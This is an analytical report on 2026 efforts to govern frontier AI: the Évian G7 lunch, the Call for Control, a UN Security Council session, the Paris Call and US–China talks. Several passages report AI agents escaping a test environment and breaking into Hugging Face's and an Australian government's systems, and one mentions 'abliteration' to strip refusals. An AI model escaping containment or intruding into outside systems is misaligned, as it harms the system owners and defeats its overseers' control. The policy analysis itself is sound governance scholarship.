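In 2026, heads of government and lab chiefs tried to agree on how to control frontier AI through four linked events, which produced two signed texts but no treaty. The first was a lunch at the G7 summit in June. On 21 September a group of leaders published an open call, a declaration that other governments may sign later. Two days later, three chief executives addressed the UN Security Council. The series ended with the Paris Declaration in November.

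### The lunch at Évian

France hosted the 2026 G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains. On the last day, 17 June, the leaders had a long closed lunch with the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI sat next to President Trump and spoke first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, also attended, as did executives from smaller firms such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere.

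Altman proposed an international forum that would set standards for testing models, analyse their capabilities and risks impartially, and give governments a place to cooperate. The United States might lead it, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he chaired for seven years.

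Other governments had a reason besides safety to be interested. A few days earlier, the Trump administration had made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models, Mythos and Fable, on national-security grounds. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters he hoped common standards would help countries keep access to frontier models. If they did, the forum could withhold a benefit from members that ignored the rules, which most informal bodies cannot do.

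The forum would probably have left out China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) relays a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, that Amodei urged the leaders to cooperate on access to models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. Lehane, speaking on the record, described a forum for "democratic countries", which also suggests China would be excluded. Altman called for "globally accepted standards", but standards could hardly be globally accepted without the country that has the second-strongest group of labs. Lehane's report that the room was "coalescing" around the forum needs some caution, because OpenAI proposed the forum and is the source of most of the public detail about the lunch.

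In July Hassabis suggested starting with an American standards body, set up by the government and the industry and modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Labs would voluntarily submit models for evaluation up to 30 days before release. Some Trump officials liked the idea, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying the Wall Street Journal. The United States, which was supposed to lead the forum, therefore had no domestic version to offer the other countries.

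### A call that spread by text message

Leaders of smaller countries acted next. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, asked Carney for support and received a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney discussed AI rules with President Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland, and Macron's government asked the Security Council to take up AI. Reporter.gr reports this sequence based on the Journal's conversations with leaders and their aides.

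By 21 September Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, had a two-page text and 20 more signatures. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
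3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

An open call, unlike a summit declaration, doesn't need wording that the most reluctant government will accept. Støre and Stubb could write the text they wanted and let doubtful governments stay out, which may be why it mentions thresholds, a subject that the network of testing institutes has avoided. The drawback was that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

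Recruiting by text message also favours leaders who already know one another. Six of the 20 countries that signed are Nordic or Baltic, but the initiators also reached well beyond their neighbours, to Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories asked companies to develop protocols that include "mandatory" testing but didn't name anyone to enforce it, so a company can make a test mandatory under its own rules and later change them. The third demand is only to "explore" an institution, and the signatories didn't specify any thresholds, as Hindustan Times's *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. They also didn't ask for a slowdown, although Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for one earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

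António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call on the day it appeared. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, was more critical, arguing in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the United States could already use European legislation and existing laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon change how executives behave. His argument is strongest for incidents that break an existing law and weaker for a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone.

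### Three chief executives at the Security Council

The Security Council is a formal body that can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. France, which held the Council's monthly presidency, used the 23 September session for a briefing and a debate. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but according to the monitoring group Security Council Report, this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

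Events that summer gave the Council concrete incidents to discuss. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems during similar tests. On the day of the session, Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June.

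Altman spoke in New York, and Amodei and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, spoke by video. The fourth invited speaker, Yoshua Bengio, spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. About two days before the meeting, Business Standard's *DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic to brief UN Security Council on AI* reported that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot had also been invited to make statements, but that DeepSeek's founder did not plan to attend. No one from a Chinese company spoke, which was a loss because the heads of China's leading labs have rarely discussed in public whether their systems could evade human control.

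The speakers' requests overlapped a good deal, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records.

| Speaker | On incidents | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities |
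| Amodei | A notification system for incidents that affect global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests; ways for states to verify commitments |
| Delangue | Stronger disclosure rules, possibly including mandatory release of an agent's full activity record | Wider use of open-source AI |

All four wanted better incident reporting, but they differed on who the reports were for. Altman's secure channels would serve governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Delangue wanted the complete records open to the wider world, which would help more defenders but could also teach attackers. He had a practical reason to distrust closed systems. His company had used a Chinese model to fight off the OpenAI agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks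 as systems grow more powerful*.

Bengio also directly challenged the executives over the labs' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. He said the race resulted from their own choices. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but that the risks were bigger than any one company.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, rejected any new structure of global governance. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, condemned attempts to form an "us-versus-them clique" in technology, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported. The coalition discussed at Évian would fit that description. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to be between governments, according to 尚 and 谭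 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. That would exclude the labs from the dialogue. The session ended without an agreement, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* noted.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presents the meeting as a continuation of the Évian lunch. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government published it as the Paris Declaration.

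The text has three commitments, and the verbs vary a lot in strength.

| Commitment | Firm promises | Qualified or open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | Everyone will establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management, and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | A shared repository "could" include testing protocols and results |
| Responsibility by role | Labs will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build ways to shut models down | Labs will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; governments "recognize the need" for clear rules on liability |
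| Information sharing and early warning | Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing incident reports and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The first commitment's framework is meant to cover loss of control and misuse, especially in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The promise to publish is firm, but it applies only to "non-sensitive" findings. The signatories did not define that term, so a lab or government that dislikes a result can probably find a reason to call it sensitive.

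The text's strongest wording is in the second commitment, where the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this requires depends on the country. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific rules, so American labs may have few national standards to comply with at home. In the EU, they have to obey the AI Act whether or not they signed in Paris.

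The promise on independent evaluation is weaker because it adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" to "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A lab can turn an evaluator away by calling the test inappropriate or disproportionate, or by pointing out that it has never allowed such a test before. The Call for Control had asked for independent evaluation with sufficient access, without these exceptions.

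The shutdown promise has more substance, because labs must be able to stop models during training and internal use as well as after release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a rule about released products would not have covered them. The promise covers only operations within a lab's control, which leaves out copies that other people have downloaded. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish the weights of some of their models. The labs acknowledge the risk of "abliteration" (altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests) but don't promise any particular response.

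Labs also promise to work on a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight. Because this is a promise of effort, a company could keep it for years without appointing anyone.

The third commitment is the most cautious, although incident reporting was the only request all four speakers had made to the Security Council. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, and Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, supported it. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they agreed only to recognise the value of exploring whether a shared mechanism would help and what it might cover. The disagreement over who should read the reports may be part of the reason. A company may also worry that a candid report will be used against it in court.

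The firmest promise in this part is that governments will offer employees secure whistleblowing channels to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Such reports could shorten the detection lag on which cooperation between rivals depends. But only the governments that signed made this promise, so an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco gains no new channel to American officials.

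The text sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and it doesn't name anyone to draft the common framework. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. It is milder than the Call for Control on testing and on institutions. The milder wording may have come from the companies, since only political leaders had signed the earlier call, or from France, which had stayed out of it.

### Who signed?

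Sources disagree on who signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government's website, Government.nl, lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, both give six governments and ten companies. They omit Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and add the Japanese lab Sakana AI.

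The Dutch list is probably the better guide to which governments signed. The Netherlands is itself a signatory, and its page lists those named as having signed on 9 November. The nine governments are the same nine whose leaders attended the meeting, according to the French communiqué. The Dutch could have mistaken an attendance list for a list of signatories, but their list of companies makes this less likely. It includes Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, which the communiqué does not list as present, and omits Sakana AI, which the communiqué does list. The press figures may come from an early list that lacked the last few governments. It remains unclear whether Sakana AI signed.

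A treaty avoids this confusion by naming a depositary, a government or official who keeps the original text, records each signature with its date and informs the other parties. The UN secretary-general does this for hundreds of treaties. The Paris Call has no depositary and remains open to new signatures, so lists compiled at different times can differ. The Call for Control had a similar but milder problem. The Finnish page lists leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, while Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

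Because of this uncertainty, if Sakana AI had a serious incident and gave evaluators no information about it, critics could not say with confidence that it had broken a promise. Britain's position matters more, because it coordinates the network of testing institutes that the Paris Call is supposed to strengthen. An informal agreement can solve this problem without becoming a treaty. More than 140 states have subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding agreement on ballistic missiles, and Austria keeps its records and circulates its documents. France could do the same with one dated list.

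The United States took part without signing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended the Évian lunch and then the Paris meeting, which let the US government hear what American companies were offering foreign governments without making any commitments itself. Because it didn't sign, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were in the odd position of promising to work under the oversight of national authorities when their own government had made no such promise.

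Google and Meta did not sign either, although both had sent executives to Évian. Their reasons may differ. Zuckerberg had lobbied against an American standards body, whereas Hassabis had proposed one, so Google's absence is not good evidence that it opposes common testing. The Paris Call covers two of the strongest American labs but not their largest American rivals, and no Chinese company or government agency signed it. A lab that delays a release to give evaluators access still has to worry about competitors that made no such promise.

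### Britain's plan for the G20

The next attempt at a wider agreement may come through the G20, a group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, which Britain will chair in 2027. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister after the Évian lunch, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that his foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of the presidency. Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'* reports that Miliband also told the council Britain would push for a common set of global standards.

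The G20 would bring the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, into the same negotiations. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call has both countries' signatures. But G20 leaders normally issue declarations by consensus. Going by the Finnish and Dutch lists, nine of the G20's 21 members have signed at least one of the two texts. Britain would need agreement from the other twelve, including the United States, China, India and Russia, and each of them could insist on milder wording.

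Britain could instead do as Støre and Stubb did and collect signatures from willing members alongside the summit. That would be easier, but it would probably produce another list without the countries that host most of the frontier labs. Carney raised a more ambitious precedent at Évian, the Financial Stability Board. G20 leaders agreed to create it, with US support, at a summit that Britain hosted in London in April 2009, during a financial crisis.

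## What can envoys achieve between the United States and China?

The United States and China have been trying to discuss frontier AI directly since 2023. So far they have reached two brief understandings about keeping humans in charge of weapons and made a plan to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's senior director for technology and national security co-led the American side with the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China's foreign ministry put its North America and Oceania department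 in charge, rather than its arms-control department.

That choice fits what each side seems to have wanted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as treating the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks.

No second round of talks followed. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and neither the channel nor the State Department post survived the change. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House aides ran the talks, not institutions that could evaluate models. The new administration renamed the American testing institute but kept it, which gives this explanation some support. Still, the change of president cannot explain the lack of a second round in the eight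 months between Geneva and the inauguration, when the same people were in office. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the problem at the research group GovAI, writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes.

The one concrete result of that period came from the leaders themselves, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine, so they probably gave up little by agreeing.

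In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue. China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to launch one, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). Washington did not at first issue a formal statement of its own.

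Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks in New York. China Central Television named them as the two lead officials. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. That is accurate, but it omits the AI talks the two governments had already held in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

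Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments announced a standing dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A disagreement over a name does little harm, but relying on each side's own summary in this way would be much riskier for a promise about what a lab may release.

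Both sides gave some idea of what they wanted from the November round. Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese state-media commentary, 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on a person involved in the negotiations and set out three directions:

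- a common way to classify and grade AI risks, including a definition of a major one;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report;
- a broader discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

Incident reporting is the clearest overlap. But a week after Bessent's speech, public statements had not explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

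Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human taking part (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's summary said AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once, which nobody has publicly answered.

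A 2015 agreement had a similar weakness. The two governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Whether a person is "involved" is hardly easier to judge, since an army can have someone approve whatever the system recommends.

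The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. By early December neither government appeared to have announced it had taken place. АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. That would be the two leaders' fourth meeting of the year.

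Military talks between the two countries show that regular meetings between the right people do not guarantee an agreement. Defence officials held a two-day working group on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters between their forces. Unlike the AI dialogue, these groups have a settled subject and members who handle it at home. Even so, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because views differed within the American administration.

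### Why the two lead officials may not be able to deliver

Bessent and He can each speak for his country's leader, but neither runs the agencies that would have to carry out an agreement on frontier models. Asia Society divides the work a government has to do into five functions and finds that both governments spread them across several agencies.

| Function | Main bodies in the United States | Main bodies in China |
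|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Judging security threats | The National Security Agency and civilian cyber agencies | The state-security and public-security ministries and the army |
| Industrial policy | The Commerce Department | The state planning commission and the industry ministry |
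| Diplomacy | The State Department, with the Treasury leading these talks | The foreign ministry, with He leading these talks |
| Political approval | The president | Xi and the party's top leadership |

Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but labs cooperate with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

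China has no direct equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions presented in Paris in February 2025, is a network of existing institutes, several of which test models, though the network itself does not. An American official who wanted to compare test results with a Chinese counterpart would first have to find out which institute, if any, could speak for the government.

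The two lead officials face different problems. Bessent has Trump's confidence and authority over the trade talks, but the Treasury has little history in AI policy, and his small staff has to coordinate many agencies that want to take part. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade negotiations, but two more senior members of the party leadership have more direct responsibility for AI. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, and Cai Qi has influence over the regulator that approves generative AI services for public use.

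Suppose the two men agreed that every lab must test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Bessent would have to get the Commerce Department and the security agencies to agree on a test, then persuade American labs to accept a requirement that current law does not impose. He would need the support of colleagues who outrank him. An envoy in either position needs a mandate from the leader to settle disputes between agencies, and access to the leader helps him get one. He also needs a technical team to judge whether the test works.

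An envoy's access also does not protect a channel from disputes over other issues. Few officials could have had more standing than John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, who had been a senator and secretary of state. China still suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

Officials in the trade channel meet often, and both leaders care about the results, so AI gets attention there that it might not get in a separate technical committee. But the same two officials also handle tariffs and chips, so either government could offer progress on AI safety in exchange for a trade concession, or withhold it after a trade dispute. Kimmel argues that export controls should stay in economic talks, separate from the safety discussion.

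Technical exchanges are difficult because Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily hear this as a request for sensitive American technology. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants these capabilities to spread to third parties. Both countries also have existing work to build on. American nuclear specialists have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, and China's national AI safety framework lists misuse in all three fields.

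### What scientists and labs discuss outside government

Private experts have met far more often than officials. Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

The best-known forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin from China. It first met in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement set out "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself on its own, seeking power, deceiving its creators and helping build weapons of mass destruction.

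The Venice statement, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, focused more on how to enforce such limits. It proposed an international body that would get states to adopt minimum precautions, including model registration. Developers would submit a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that a system is unlikely to cause harm. Models that reached an early-warning threshold would face stricter checks, and states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research that would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development.

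Labs joined a broader meeting in Singapore in April 2025, held alongside a large machine-learning conference. The more than 100 participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from China and the United States. They produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after deployment. Its most useful point for diplomacy is that rivals can share some safety research without giving up a competitive advantage. The participants agreed on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid, and their agreement did not bind their employers.

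In October 2026, a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. The American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Concordia could describe the views of Chinese researchers and companies, but it could not speak for the Chinese government.

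### Did any of these ideas reach officials?

Incident reporting is the best candidate for an idea that the two governments took from the scientists' meetings. The Venice scientists asked safety authorities to set up incident reporting in September 2024, and two years later Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for incidents. But officials could have got the idea elsewhere. California and New York had passed laws that require labs to report serious incidents, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the summit. Bengio, who attended the Venice meeting, also asked the Security Council for a shared reporting mechanism in the week of Xi's visit. None of this shows which source, if any, the negotiators used.

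The personal connections are easier to trace than the ideas, at least in China. The foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including a Tsinghua University institute led by Xue Lan. Xue also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and is one of the senior figures behind China's network of safety institutes. Yao and Zhang, who signed the scientists' red-lines statements, are prominent in the same network.

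The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. Two months later, Chinese standards officials issued a new version of the national AI safety framework that covers loss of control. It is doubtful that the officials borrowed directly from the July text, because a standards document usually takes longer than two months to write. They may have borrowed from the researchers less directly, or both groups may have been responding to the same developments.

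The American government seems harder to reach. Asia Society says that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. A proposal that both groups of scientists support could therefore reach a Chinese ministry well before American officials consider it.

Supporters of these dialogues often cite the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements, but does not trace how any proposal made at a meeting ended up in a treaty. He also co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the scientists in Venice, so he is not a neutral judge.

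### What former negotiators think is possible

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. One group had taken part in official US–China talks under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was involved in current Track 2 work on AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance of meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks. Kimmel does not say how many people were in either group, so the results may rest on only a few people.

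Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former negotiators, however, gave only two topics a better than 50 per cent chance of productive talks:

- nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding;
- the use of new models to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software.

The Track 2 experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and also saw the topics as more urgent. Experience probably explains part of the gap. A diplomat who has watched China suspend talks over Taiwan, or seen a defence hotline go unanswered in 2023, as Kimmel recalls, will expect less from the next channel. Selection may also contribute, because people who doubt that US–China dialogue can work are unlikely to organise it.

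The negotiators could also be too pessimistic. Most of their experience predates the recent meetings between Trump and Xi, and the AI incidents of summer 2026 gave both governments new reasons to talk. But some proposals from the safety community would require a great deal from both countries. Kimmel cites a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029. China has been building up its nuclear forces instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position, and Kimmel expects it to approach AI the same way.

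The topics that Kimmel ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The first three concern dangers that outsiders could pose to both countries. Bessent's remark in May about keeping models from terrorists fits this list. The agenda that he and Chinese state media described for November is broader, and neither account singles out biological weapons.

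### Containment and stalling

Some Chinese commentators see the talks as part of an American effort to hold China back. One of them, whom Asia Times identifies as Chen, argues that Washington will not compromise on China's main concerns, access to technology and looser export controls. He says the United States wants AI rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. He also called Trump's friendly approach a tactic for the midterm elections in early November and predicted that containment would become more obvious afterward.

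Events have partly supported his view. On 16 November, after the elections and three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the United States needed to keep its technological lead. Trump still went to Shenzhen and discussed human control of military AI, though by then he had no electoral reason to do so. The United States seems to want both the talks and the restrictions, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the talks will not end the restrictions.

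American critics have the opposite worry, that China will use long negotiations to delay measures it dislikes while conceding very little. They point to slow enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments. They also doubt that the two sides mean the same thing by terms such as "secure and controllable", which can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology industry. Kimmel takes these complaints seriously and adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, since talks make them look responsible and give them something to list in a summit document.

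So far the talks have not stopped Washington from acting on its own, as the new chip rules show. The stalling argument would be stronger if American officials began postponing domestic safety measures while waiting for China to agree. Kimmel responds to the critics by proposing to leave censorship and export controls out of the safety talks and begin with exchanges of information that require little of either country and cover dangers they both face.

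People who favour the dialogue disagree about how much to ask of it. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin, three days before the planned November round, that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that even this mechanism is too ambitious for the next phase. It recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the main agencies, without any trading of concessions.

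That modest version would partly answer both sets of critics, because China would not have to accept limits and the United States would not have to wait for a deal. Technical experts could agree on what counts as a serious incident or investigate why their tests of the same model give different results. They could not answer the question American researchers put to Concordia, which was whether each country would slow down if the other did. Only the two leaders could answer that, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

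## On what terms can companies sit beside states?

On 29 September 2026, a few days after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump and six companies signed an AI safety agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page text alongside him, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text looks a little like an agreement between governments, except that Trump heads the government that regulates all six companies, and none of them has comparable power over him.

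Labs take part in informal bodies in five main roles, and the terms differ in each.

| Role | What the lab gives | What it gains | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | Time and opinions | Access to leaders and early influence on what they discuss | The host, who can leave it off the next guest list |
| Briefer | A public account of the risks | Credibility, and the chance to describe the problem first | Journalists, rivals and anyone else who can compare its words with its conduct |
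| Signatory | A public promise | A better reputation, and perhaps a lighter law | Customers, investors and sometimes a consumer-protection agency |
| Party under evaluation | Early access to a model and its safeguards | Expert testing, and a defence if something later goes wrong | The testing institute, which can report what it finds but usually cannot stop a release |
| Joint author of standards | Technical knowledge, tests and draft text | Rules it knows it can follow | Whoever has to approve the standard, if anyone does |

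Anthropic played all five roles between June and September 2026. Amodei was a guest at the Évian lunch, briefed the Security Council in September and signed Trump's text six days later. American and British officials tested the company's newest models before their release in June. By the end of that month, Anthropic was drafting an industry standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A company that signs a commitment takes a legal risk that a guest does not. In the Joint Commitment, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. The text, which Trump called morally binding, creates no new legal requirement. But the US Federal Trade Commission can punish companies that break public promises, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative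 Solution*, so it could act against a lab that promised an audit and never arranged one.

The White House has since added deadlines. The companies have until 31 December to set up the safety teams and evaluator partnerships, and until 31 January 2027 for the controls and committees. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

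### What a home government can take away

A lab's home government can end its cooperation with other countries at very short notice, as the United States did in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

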